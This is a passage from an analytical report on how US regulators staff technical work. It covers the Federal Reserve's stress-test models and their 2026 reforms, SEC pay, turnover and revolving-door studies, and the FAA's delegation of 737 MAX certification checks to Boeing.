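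The legal obstacles were not absolute. Frame and colleagues say OFHEO's own reading of the requirement for a reproducible test may have been part of the problem. OFHEO also issued technical amendments to the rule in December 2006, so it could change the text when it chose to. No one has shown that it tried to update the default model and failed. Frame and colleagues infer OFHEO's caution from its circumstances, and they worked for the Federal Reserve System, which at the time kept the details of its own models private.

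Skilled staff could therefore have fixed the old parameters and the missing variables, and might have challenged the early rise in house prices. They could not have changed the interest-rate scenarios or the legal minimum, both of which Congress had written into law. They also could not have given OFHEO the power to close a failed company, which bank supervisors had.

### How the Federal Reserve assembled its modellers

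The Federal Reserve started building its own risk models in an emergency. In February 2009 the Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, announced a stress test of the 19 US banking groups with more than $100 billion in assets. More than 150 examiners, analysts and economists from several agencies worked on it. They started with the banks' loss estimates and challenged them using their own calculations and comparisons between banks. In May supervisors told ten of the banks to raise a total of about $75 billion.

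Many observers credited the exercise with calming investors, but its models were only part of the reason. The Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise enough privately, so supervisors could publish bad news about a bank without causing its collapse.

The Federal Reserve then made the test annual and, over the next few years, replaced the banks' estimates with its own models. It recruited much of the team from economists and analysts at its Washington headquarters and the regional reserve banks. Few other regulators could do the same. The Federal Reserve already employed hundreds of economists to study the economy and advise on interest rates, so it could move people who knew how to estimate default models into supervision, while OFHEO had to build up its staff from nothing. The Federal Reserve also sets its own pay and covers its costs from its own income instead of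 an annual appropriation.

### Compulsory data, loan by loan

The modellers also had an advantage in information. Since the early 2010s the Federal Reserve has required large banks to file reports known as the Y-14. Every month the banks submit data on individual mortgages, home equity loans and credit card accounts, and every quarter they report on each corporate loan of $1 million or more, their trading positions and their income.

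A bank cannot submit a sample it chose itself, a tactic that Meyer's teams at the FTC had to resist. Every bank fills in the same forms, so the modellers can also apply the same equations to all of them. Banks with similar loans therefore get similar projected losses, even if one bank's own analysts are more optimistic.

The models project each bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters of a hypothetical recession. In the June 2026 test, the Federal Reserve projected losses of nearly $708 billion at 32 banks. It projected that their combined capital ratio (their highest-quality capital divided by their risk-weighted assets) would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%.

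Since 2020 these results have fed directly into each bank's capital requirement. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 percentage points in the test and it plans dividends worth another 0.5 points, it must hold a stress capital buffer of 3.5% above the ordinary minimum. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that is $35 billion. The buffer is at least 2.5%, however well the bank does. Few technical units affect their regulator's requirements so directly. A modeller's choice of equation can cost a bank billions of dollars, so banks have a strong reason to dispute it.

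### Who checks the supervisor's models?

The Federal Reserve holds its own models to the standard of independent checking that it set for banks. A separate group of its staff validates the stress-test models, and in 2012 the Fed set up a council of outside academics to advise on the validation.

In 2015 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reported that internal reviews of the model validation work had already identified problems with staffing, dependence on key people and changes that modellers made late in the annual cycle, which left validators little time before the results became binding. The inspector general also wanted a fuller inventory of the models and better records of anything that had limited a validator's checks. An organisation with hundreds of economists could still depend on key people because only a few of them knew a given model.

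In a 2016 review, GAO found that the Federal Reserve had concentrated on the risks of individual models and paid too little attention to the system as a whole. Separate teams may estimate mortgage losses and trading losses well, but a bank's capital requirement depends on the combined result. GAO recommended testing how much uncertainty in the individual models could change the final capital ratios. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, an error of half a percentage point in either direction would amount to $5 billion of capital.

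Neither review found anything like OFHEO's failure. The Federal Reserve was revising its models regularly, and the late changes that worried the inspector general resulted partly from these revisions.

### The dispute over publishing the models

For years the Federal Reserve published descriptions of its models but withheld the full equations. Large banks objected that they could not predict a capital requirement worth billions of dollars, and that it changed from year to year without explanation. Some officials agreed, including Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021, who favoured more disclosure (Hintze, 2026).

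In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would change its stress test, and banking groups sued it the same month. Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, later complained that the Federal Reserve had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published its models and proposed to seek comment every year on its scenarios and any important changes to the models.

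One argument for publishing the models is fairness. A firm should be able to see the calculation that determines what it must do and challenge mistakes, as it could with any other rule. Publication may also improve the models. The Federal Reserve's economists have the data, but a bank's staff may know why a type of loan behaves differently from what the data suggest. Bowman said in February 2026 that public feedback would let the Federal Reserve "correct any deficiencies" in its models. The weaknesses that the inspector general and GAO found support her argument, since outsiders could catch errors that a small group of validators misses.

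The fullest case against the proposals came from Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, who remained a governor and voted against them. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) argued that yearly public review would make the models slow to change while banks kept inventing new products. He also expected a "one-way ratchet", in which each round of comments would push requirements down because banks would object when a model overstated their losses but not when it understated them.

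Barr's third worry was that banks would game the test. Suppose the published model projects losses of 2% on some type of loan in a recession, while a bank's own analysts expect 6%. On $10 billion of these loans, the test would count $200 million of losses when the bank expects $600 million. A bank that has the equations can search for such loans and buy more of them. If many banks do this, they end up with the same underestimated risk. Banks might also neglect their own models and copy the supervisor's, which Barr called a "model monoculture". Hintze reports one reply, that examiners can watch for gaming, but this would give them more work.

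OFHEO's history supports the warning about slow change more than the warning about gaming. Its model was fully public and stayed the same for years. Frame and colleagues say that publication would have allowed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to take risks the model missed, but they do not show that the companies did so deliberately. The loans the researchers examined became only modestly riskier by the measures available.

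The Federal Reserve differs from OFHEO in that it has its own income and far more authority over the firms it supervises. It must also revisit its models every year under its new process, whereas OFHEO's rule did not require it to revisit its model. But like OFHEO, the Federal Reserve now has to justify important changes in public to the firms that will pay for them.

### Changes to the models themselves

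The October 2025 package also revised the credit, market and operational risk models. According to Barr, the new versions would have raised the banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, which is worth about $115 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its income model to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would rely on banks' own estimates, and banks would have a reason to make them more optimistic.

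One of the proposed changes would have removed regional variation from projected mortgage losses. A national average can miss the worst losses. If house prices fall by 10% everywhere, most borrowers still own a house worth more than their loan. If prices fall by 30% in a third of the country and stay level elsewhere, the average fall is the same, but many borrowers in the affected third owe more than their house is worth and may default. Local house prices were among the additions that most improved Frame and colleagues' version of the OFHEO model. The Federal Reserve's model is different and may not benefit as much from regional detail, but the OFHEO result is a reason for caution about removing it.

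### What the Federal Reserve decided in 2026

While it considered the comments, the Federal Reserve ran the 2026 test mostly with the previous year's models and voted in February to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027. Barr dissented, arguing that the comment process was bound to cause such stagnation, with buffers "at outdated levels". Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital fell by less in the June test than in any other since the 2020 reform, but the results did not change how much capital any bank had to hold that year. One frozen year during a transition is weak evidence of lasting stagnation, but it shows that consultation can delay the use of new results.

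The Federal Reserve's first consultation on scenarios drew only five comments on those proposed for 2026. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, and other trade associations had written jointly about the scenarios. The Federal Reserve described the comments as covering a range of views. Still, with so few responses, organised banking groups can easily supply much of the technical argument, which is the condition for Barr's ratchet. Independent economists would have to spend weeks of unpaid work on the models to balance these groups.

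Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026) reports that the Board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. Barr voted against them. Bao's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the final rules closely follow the 2025 proposals. The Federal Reserve will invite comment every year on its scenarios and on important model changes. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's last two stress test results.

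The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly movement in requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging results over two years would produce the same reduction on its own if results varied randomly around a steady level. Each year, the average gains the newest result and loses the one from two years earlier, so it changes by half the difference between them. But averaging also delays the response to real changes in risk. If a bank becomes riskier and its result rises from 3% to 5%, its buffer rises only to 4% in the first year.

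Banking groups welcomed the reforms, saying that public participation makes the test more accurate and helps banks plan their capital. Bao reports that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, instead wants the Federal Reserve to stop using the test to set capital and use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Modellers could then change the test quickly, and banks would have a weaker claim to see every equation in advance. But a bad result would no longer automatically raise a bank's capital requirement, so supervisors would have to persuade or order each bank to act, as the OCC had to at JPMorgan.

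The new process will also take up modellers' time. Under the proposed timetable (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025), the Federal Reserve publishes draft scenarios by 15 October, allows at least 30 days for comment, and issues the final version by 15 February. It then has to publish full documentation of the models by 15 May, shortly before the results come out in June. Barr warned in 2025 that this was unrealistic "at existing staffing and resource levels". Later the same month, Bowman announced staff cuts in the Washington supervision division, which runs the stress test together with staff from the reserve banks.

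## Pay, market specialists and moves to industry at the US Securities and Exchange Commission

The Federal Reserve was able to assemble its stress-test modellers quickly partly because it sets its own pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, investment firms and companies' financial reports, had to use the ordinary civil service scale until Congress granted it pay parity in 2002. Its staffing records from around that year help show whether higher pay makes specialists more likely to stay. SEC employees also often leave for law firms and financial companies, and economists have studied their careers to test whether regulators who expect to join an industry treat it more leniently.

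### A third of the staff in three years

More than 1,000 people, about a third of the SEC's staff, left between 1998 and 2000, according to GAO's *Human Capital Challenges Require Management Attention* (2001). GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) found that the shortage delayed work such as reviewing rule filings and issuing guidance. The SEC's *Pay Parity Implementation*, a plan sent to Congress in 2002, estimated that new employees were at most 50% productive by the end of their first year and 80% by the end of their second. Examiners who left in 1999 had stayed for only 1.9 years on average, so many were leaving just as they became productive.

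GAO surveyed the SEC's current and former lawyers, accountants and examiners, and 78% of the former staff and 70% of the current staff called pay an important reason to leave. Congress was considering a bill to raise SEC pay that year, which gave current staff a motive to stress it, but former staff had nothing to gain and cited it more often. Among the former staff, 57% also cited poor chances of promotion. This was partly a complaint about pay, since people near the top of their grade could earn much more only by being promoted.

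Other regulators paid more for similar work. Congress had freed several bank regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale in 1989, after a crisis among savings banks. In fiscal 2002 a second-year SEC lawyer could earn at most $72,000, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation could pay a similar lawyer up to $97,800. The SEC did not hope to match private employers, which were offering its departing senior lawyers $185,000 to $250,000.

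### What pay parity changed

The 2002 law let the SEC pay salaries comparable to those at the bank regulators. The agency planned minimum raises of about 8% in Washington and 11% in New York, with more for many experienced lawyers, accountants and examiners. It estimated the cost at $76 million for fiscal 2003.

By that year turnover was down to 1.5%, the SEC's chairman said in Government Executive's *Chairman says filling vacant SEC jobs has been difficult* (2004). But it had started to fall before the law passed:

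| Annual turnover | SEC, 2000 | SEC, 2001 | Whole government, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All permanent staff | 13.8% | 8.5% | 6.4% |
| Lawyers | 17.5% | 9.9% | 6.6% |
| Accountants | 13.8% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Examiners | 13.9% | 9.3% | 5.2% |

In March 2001 the SEC won approval to pay higher "special rates" to experienced lawyers, accountants and examiners. Private employers were hiring less at the time, because the technology boom had ended in 2000 and a recession began that same month.

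A rough calculation from the SEC's turnover rates and GAO's breakdown of SEC staff implies that turnover in these three professions fell from about 16% to 9%, or by almost half. Among everyone else, few of whom qualified for extra pay, it fell from about 10% to just under 8%, or by a quarter. The difference suggests that the special rates helped. But the boom had probably raised demand for lawyers and accountants more than for support staff, so turnover among lawyers and accountants might have fallen further even without the special rates.

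The later figure of 1.5% cannot be normal, because at that rate employees would stay for 67 years on average. Many people were probably waiting for the job market to recover. Government Executive's *Job satisfaction increasing at financial regulatory agency* (2004) reported that a second GAO survey found staff happier with their pay and jobs than in 2001. But the SEC had also introduced programmes to improve work-life balance since 2001, and GAO drew its second sample only from people who had stayed.

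Recruitment remained difficult. Congress raised the SEC's budget by 45% in 2003, mostly to hire 842 people, but the agency returned $103 million because it could not fill hundreds of posts, according to Government Executive's *SEC to return part of its 2003 appropriations* (2003). This was partly because the budget arrived five months late. Accountants were still scarce in 2004, when companies also wanted more of them after the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

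A general pay rise is an expensive way to retain people because most of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway. If pay parity cut turnover among the SEC's 3,000 employees from its 2000 level to the government average, it prevented about 220 departures a year, at a cost of roughly $340,000 each. If turnover would have stayed at its 2001 level without the law, pay parity prevented only about 60 a year, at more than $1.2 million each. These figures don't count other benefits, such as better applicants.

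Targeted raises cost less, but they have to be adjusted as other pay rises. The SEC began paying its economists more in 2000, under an earlier law, and had a net gain of eight economists over the next two years or so. In 1992 it had got special rates for some lawyers and accountants, about 10% above base pay. From 1994 other federal employees received annual locality pay increases, meant to narrow the gap with non-federal pay in the same area. Staff on special rates did not get these increases, so their advantage soon shrank.

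### Specialists after the Madoff fraud

The SEC's next staffing problem was a lack of people who understood complex trading. In December 2008 Bernard Madoff admitted that his investment business was a fraud that paid earlier clients with later clients' money. The SEC had received warnings about him since 1992. Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist, had repeatedly told the agency that Madoff's returns were too steady to be real, and that his supposed strategy would have required more options than were traded on the market.

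In 2009 the SEC's inspector general found that inexperienced staff had examined or investigated Madoff's business several times without confirming his trades with an independent party. The clearing house that records who owns US shares could have told them he did not hold the shares he claimed. Making that check required knowledge of how trades settle and enough doubt about Madoff to ask, but no advanced mathematics.

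In September 2009 the SEC set up a Division of Risk, Strategy, and Financial Innovation, its first new division since 1972. It brought together the agency's economists and risk analysts and recruited specialists in derivatives, trading and quantitative finance. The SEC renamed it the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis in 2013.

The division's analysts helped build a screen that flags suspicious hedge funds by comparing their reported returns with those their stated strategies should produce. In December 2011 the SEC announced fraud charges against several managers the screen had helped identify. Such a screen can detect returns that are implausibly high or smooth, as Madoff's were, but it may miss a manager who invents ordinary returns.

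A court decision gave the economists more influence over rules. In July 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' nominations of company directors because the agency had not properly assessed the rule's economic effects. Ignoring the economists now risked losing a whole rule in court, and in March 2012 the SEC's senior lawyer and chief economist issued guidance telling rule-writing teams to involve economists from the start.

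### Buying a market data system

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The SEC and the futures market regulator took almost five months to publish a full account of this "flash crash". Staff had to collect trading records from about a dozen exchanges and many private venues and line them up before they could analyse them. Without a system for handling the data, having more economists would not have shortened this work much.

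In 2012 the SEC bought a market data system from Tradeworx, a high-speed trading firm that had built the technology for its own use. The contract was worth about $2.5 million, roughly the annual cost of a dozen specialists at $200,000 each. The Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS) started running in January 2013. It collects about a billion records a day from the data feeds that exchanges sell to traders, with times accurate to a millionth of a second. Analysts can use it to reconstruct the orders waiting on an exchange at any moment and to study a disruption within days.

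Buying MIDAS gave the SEC years of engineering work at once, whereas new recruits would first have had to build the system. It also meant the agency stored the data every day, before it knew which day it would need to study. But the SEC still needed specialists to decide what to look for. Gregg Berman, a physicist who had helped lead the flash crash inquiry, ran the group that used MIDAS.

MIDAS does not show who placed an order, so the SEC cannot identify a manipulator from it alone. The purchase also left the SEC relying on a company that traded in the markets the SEC oversees, which created a possible conflict of interest.

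Buying technology is also less reliable when nobody has built it yet. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to create a far larger database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, that would link orders to customers. In 2017 the exchanges hired Thesys, a company that grew out of Tradeworx, but replaced it in 2019 after it missed deadlines. Trading firms began reporting to the database only in 2020.

### Do staff go easy on future employers?

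Economists have two theories about officials who expect to join the industry they regulate. The quid pro quo theory predicts that they will be lenient in the hope of a job. The schooling theory predicts that they will be tough, because demanding work builds and displays the expertise that private employers pay for. The schooling incentive can distort regulation too, since officials may favour complicated rules that make their knowledge more valuable.

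*Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), by the watchdog group POGO, describes former SEC employees helping companies to influence rules, counter investigations and win exemptions. What they did after leaving is weak evidence of how they behaved at the SEC.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied that earlier period. They traced 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil accounting cases between 1990 and 2007, of whom 31% later joined private law firms. Since 93% of cases ended in settlements, winning revealed little about effort. The researchers instead looked at the damages the SEC collected, whether there was a parallel criminal case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

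SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had won larger damages in cases that included damages, but their results otherwise resembled their colleagues'. The most aggressive results came from lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile on this measure, rather than the median firm, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% greater likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% greater likelihood of charges against the chief executive. If lawyers had traded leniency for jobs, the opposite would be expected, because these firms had the most to gain from leniency. Perhaps the ablest lawyers both enforced the law more aggressively and found jobs more easily. The results changed little when the researchers controlled for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving.

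Some of the study's results did point towards leniency. On some measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers who left the SEC's Washington office for specialist firms, or who joined firms with many former SEC employees. Such firms may be paying for contacts as well as skill. The study includes only cases that the SEC filed, so it would miss any investigation that a lawyer quietly dropped.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators. If officials earned jobs through leniency, fewer should have moved to the private sector when regulators were issuing many severe orders, but more did. This fits the schooling theory, but banks under pressure may want anyone who knows the rules, however lenient that person was as a regulator. The paper calls the test "naïve to some extent",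 and its averages don't rule out the deference that Beim found among New York Fed supervisors.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examined financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. The firms' share prices rose by 0.6% on average, relative to their industry, on the day they announced the hire. In the next quarter, firm-specific share-price volatility was lower by about 7.5% of its average, and firms also reduced their borrowing. The study found little sign of lower fines or less regulatory activity in the two years before and after the hire. These findings suggest that the rise in share prices may not have reflected expectations of favours from the regulator.

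These results suggest that firms hire former regulators to manage risk, although a firm that had already decided to become safer might hire one as part of that plan. Most effects were stronger for hires from bank regulators than for hires from market regulators such as the SEC. The study could detect only public enforcement, so it is stronger evidence against flagrant favours than against quiet ones.

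### Why booms draw skilled people into banks

Even if the prospect of future jobs does not make officials lenient, agencies still lose staff. Among the bank regulators in Lucca and colleagues' sample, about 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The data may overstate this decline, because they come from online CVs, and people with long careers may leave out a brief job from the 1980s.

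*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) offers an explanation of who moves to industry. In its model, more skilled workers succeed more often in either sector, and competition forces banks to pay people what they are worth. Working for a regulator also brings a benefit, such as a sense of public service, that is the same for everyone.

Suppose a successful project is worth $200,000 to a bank, and skilled workers succeed 90% of the time and less skilled workers 60%. Ignoring any gains from misconduct, banks will pay them $180,000 and $120,000. If both groups value public service at $30,000 a year, a regulator can hire them for $150,000 and $90,000. If each person does one examination, a regulator with $9 million can get 54 successful examinations from 60 skilled workers or 60 from 100 less skilled workers. The less skilled workers are better value because the $30,000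 is a larger share of what banks would pay them.

A regulator in this model therefore hires skilled people only when it needs more staff than it can find among the less skilled. In a boom, banks raise their pay and the regulator can afford fewer people, so it gives up the skilled ones first. If a project's success becomes worth $300,000, the same $9 million hires only 60 of the less skilled. Misconduct increases because fewer and less skilled staff are watching more bankers.

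The evidence supports part of this account. Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators moved to the private sector when the economy was strong, and that better-educated staff left sooner. But the difference between education levels did not vary significantly with the economy, whereas in the model, booms draw away the ablest staff in particular. Education is only a crude measure of ability, so this result does not refute the model.

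The model also assumes that more people with less skill can make up for a lack of skill, which is a more serious problem for technical units. The SEC sent several teams to look into Madoff, and none made the decisive check. If some tasks need at least one person with the right knowledge, losing that person does far more harm than the model implies.

### Cooling-off rules

US law permanently bars former federal officials from representing others before their old agency on specific matters they personally handled. For one year after leaving, senior officials are also barred from contacting the agency on anyone else's behalf about any matter. Former officials can still work in the industry and advise colleagues there without contacting the agency themselves.

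The one-year ban depends on basic pay, so raising salaries extends it to more people. The SEC obtained broad exemptions in 2003, when it moved to its new pay system. The exemptions ended in April 2014 at the SEC's request. According to the SEC, the pay threshold was then about $157,000.

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined federal payroll records and found unusual numbers of people earning just below the pay threshold for the ban at 33 of 166 agencies. It estimates that about half the staff in these agencies would accept roughly $6,400 less a year to avoid the ban. The end of the SEC's exemptions provided a natural experiment. The cluster appeared there only after the exemptions ended, which is strong evidence that staff were protecting their outside job prospects. *Sorting for K Street* (Wirsching) reports that congressional staff responded to a similar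 rule in the same way.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also compared SEC enforcement lawyers who earned up to $5,000 above or below the threshold. After 2014, those above it now faced the ban, and they brought more cases than those below it. They were also more likely to seek freezes on defendants' assets and to file contested cases. This supports the quid pro quo theory, since lawyers with less to gain from industry became tougher.

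However, the comparison is weak. By then 94% of the lawyers near the threshold were below it, and the paper's figures imply that only about 55 annual records came from lawyers above it after the change. Those lawyers may have stayed above it because they had no plans to leave, in which case they differed from their colleagues in more than whether the ban applied to them.

The two studies of SEC lawyers could both be partly right. A lawyer might start fewer cases to avoid offending future employers, but pursue those cases aggressively to impress them. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive. On balance, the schooling theory has more support for cases already under way, but leniency remains a real possibility when staff choose cases and when employers are paying for contacts. None of these studies examines quantitative specialists separately.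 Employers probably hire them mainly for skill, which would favour the schooling theory, but this is an inference.

It is also uncertain how much cooling-off rules reduce recruitment. Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model predicts that doubling the one-year ban would reduce the supply of recruits by 0.13% and leniency by 0.5%, while abolishing it would increase supply by 0.2% and leniency by 1.7%. A different draft, summarised in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, predicts that abolishing the ban would increase supply by 0.07% and leniency by almost 3%. The effect on recruitment is tiny in both versions, but the researchers assumed, rather than measured, how strongly people respond to expected lifetime earnings. The model also doesn't account for the quality of recruits.

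These estimates also don't apply to stricter rules. The US ban is a serious obstacle for a lawyer whose next job is to argue with the SEC, but it hardly affects a data scientist who will build trading models. It therefore does little to deter technical recruits or to restrain them once they leave. A ban on working for regulated firms at all would restrain them much more, and would probably deter many applicants. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite research finding that state utility commissioners who faced restrictions after leaving office served shorter terms and struggled to find private jobs.

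This is a reason to fit the rules to the job, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) recommends. An agency might restrict lawyers' contact with former colleagues, and keep specialists off matters involving a company once they start discussing a job there. For recruits from industry, a temporary bar on cases involving their old employer may be enough. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that favouritism towards a former employer fades with time.

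### The staff losses of 2025 and 2026

During the federal workforce cuts of early 2025, the SEC offered employees $50,000 to resign or retire. Its staff fell from about 5,000 to about 4,200 in roughly a year. Pay parity could not prevent these departures, because the agency was paying people to leave. According to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*, the enforcement division alone lost hundreds of employees over two years, and the SEC restructured its regional offices. The division's director said this had not stopped him from building a "nimble" programme focused on more than the number of cases.

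The SEC brought 22% fewer enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 than in the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. The agency's total of 348 was the lowest since 1991, according to a Reuters review of its statistics described in lamplighter's *SEC Enforcement Activity Plunges Two Years Into Trump Admin* (2026), a post on the Drudge Retort. The SEC calls case counts an incomplete measure of effectiveness, which is fair, since one large fraud case can matter more than dozens of cases over late filings. It is also unclear how much the departures contributed to the decline, because the new leadership had chosen to drop some kinds of case, including many against cryptocurrency companies.

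Reversing the cuts would take time as well as money. The SEC estimated in 2002 that 800 new employees would do the work of at most 400 experienced ones by the end of their first year and about 640 by the end of their second.

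## Aviation and car safety regulators that relied on outside engineers

Two US transport regulators had too few specialists for the technology they oversaw and relied on outside engineers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it lets manufacturers' employees do most of the checks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets car safety standards and can order recalls, borrowed engineers from NASA in 2010 to investigate Toyota's electronics.

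### How the FAA delegates its checks

The FAA has delegated technical checks for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries also delegate them. It used to appoint individual engineers, many of them company employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a scheme that authorises whole companies instead. Boeing now selects, manages and pays about 1,500 "authorised representatives", employees who decide on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs meet federal rules.

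The fullest account of how this worked is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence comes from Boeing e-mails and other investigators. An inquiry by the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee was also critical, and found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests after the crashes.

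Under the new scheme, a representative's concerns went first to Boeing managers and advisers, partly so that the FAA's experts would have fewer questions to answer. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that these layers kept representatives from communicating freely with the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

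The FAA meant to delegate routine checks and do the risky or novel ones itself. But on the 737 MAX, it delegated more as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. When the nose was pointing steeply upwards, engine thrust could push it up further and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and again after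 the pilots had corrected it.

This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Some Boeing employees had known of the weaknesses for years. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Several authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative who was supposed to act for the FAA approved the plan. Another asked colleagues in 2015 whether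 MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but that concern did not reach the FAA either.

In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at lower speeds and to move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees, instead of 0.6. About three hours after managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed had not heard about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot had.

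What the FAA knew depended on the office:

| FAA office in Seattle | Its role | What it knew of the 2016 redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft evaluation group | Decided what training pilots needed | Nothing until after the first crash |
| Boeing oversight office | Supervised the delegated checks | Nothing until after the first crash |
| Aircraft certification office | Took part in test flights | Knew, but did not tell the other offices |

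Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA about the expanded system many times, and that FAA staff had seen it work in test flights. The test pilots' knowledge supports part of this account. But Boeing had not updated the certification plans, where the engineers responsible for the system's safety would have expected to find the change.

The FAA originally kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated one approval to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, then approved the aircraft in March. It wrote 88 "issue papers" on features of the 737 MAX that needed attention, none of them specifically about MCAS. The international panel thought that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have required one on MCAS, which would have shown that the system could overpower the pilots' controls. The panel was judging in hindsight, but investigators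 agree that the engineers were poorly informed. AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the transport department's inspector general found a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS at the agency.

### The size and experience of the oversight office

The FAA's Boeing oversight office had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, six of them senior, according to the international panel. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) reported 42 employees, including 23 engineers. On either count, there were more than 60 Boeing representatives for each engineer.

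The office assigned two technical employees to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new engineers with little experience of judging whether an aircraft was safe. Both employees had to do certification work themselves as well as oversee Boeing's. The panel doubted that the office had enough people, or enough experienced ones, even for the checks the FAA had kept for itself.

Warnings about FAA staffing preceded the 737 MAX crashes. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no thorough method for deciding how many people it needed to oversee delegated work, and that its inspections often turned up paperwork errors instead of safety problems. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, three unions representing its staff warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They argued that audits months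 or years after a decision were unlikely to find an unsafe design. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, but these made their prediction before the crashes, so it is more persuasive than similar criticism made afterwards.

A larger FAA office might still have missed the danger. More engineers could have asked more questions about MCAS, but they would not have seen the 2012 simulator result unless Boeing volunteered it or they knew to ask for it. The FAA needed a requirement that Boeing disclose such results, as well as people who could interpret them.

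### When managers overruled the specialists

The FAA also had specialists whose advice its managers rejected. The House committee describes three such cases:

- **Batteries on the 787:** During certification, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container. According to a former colleague, managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who approved the batteries without one. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and required a steel container.
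- **Rudder cable on the 737 MAX:** Fragments from an exploding engine could cut the cable that controls the rudder. At least six FAA specialists refused to endorse a proposal that let Boeing keep the design, and a review panel supported them. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, opposed it in all. Managers accepted the design.
- **Lightning protection on the 787:** Boeing stopped fitting copper foil that protected the fuel tanks in part of the wing, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before it had approval. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and managers reversed the decision a week later.

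The engineer in the battery case turned out to be right. The other two objections are harder to judge, because a design can be riskier than it should be and still never cause an accident. Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, and a congressional inquiry is more likely to hear about objections they wrongly dismissed than about those they rightly dismissed. The rudder case is still troubling because so many experts agreed and, according to the committee, managers gave no persuasive rebuttal. Managers overruled the experts they had, so hiring more engineers would not have changed the outcome.

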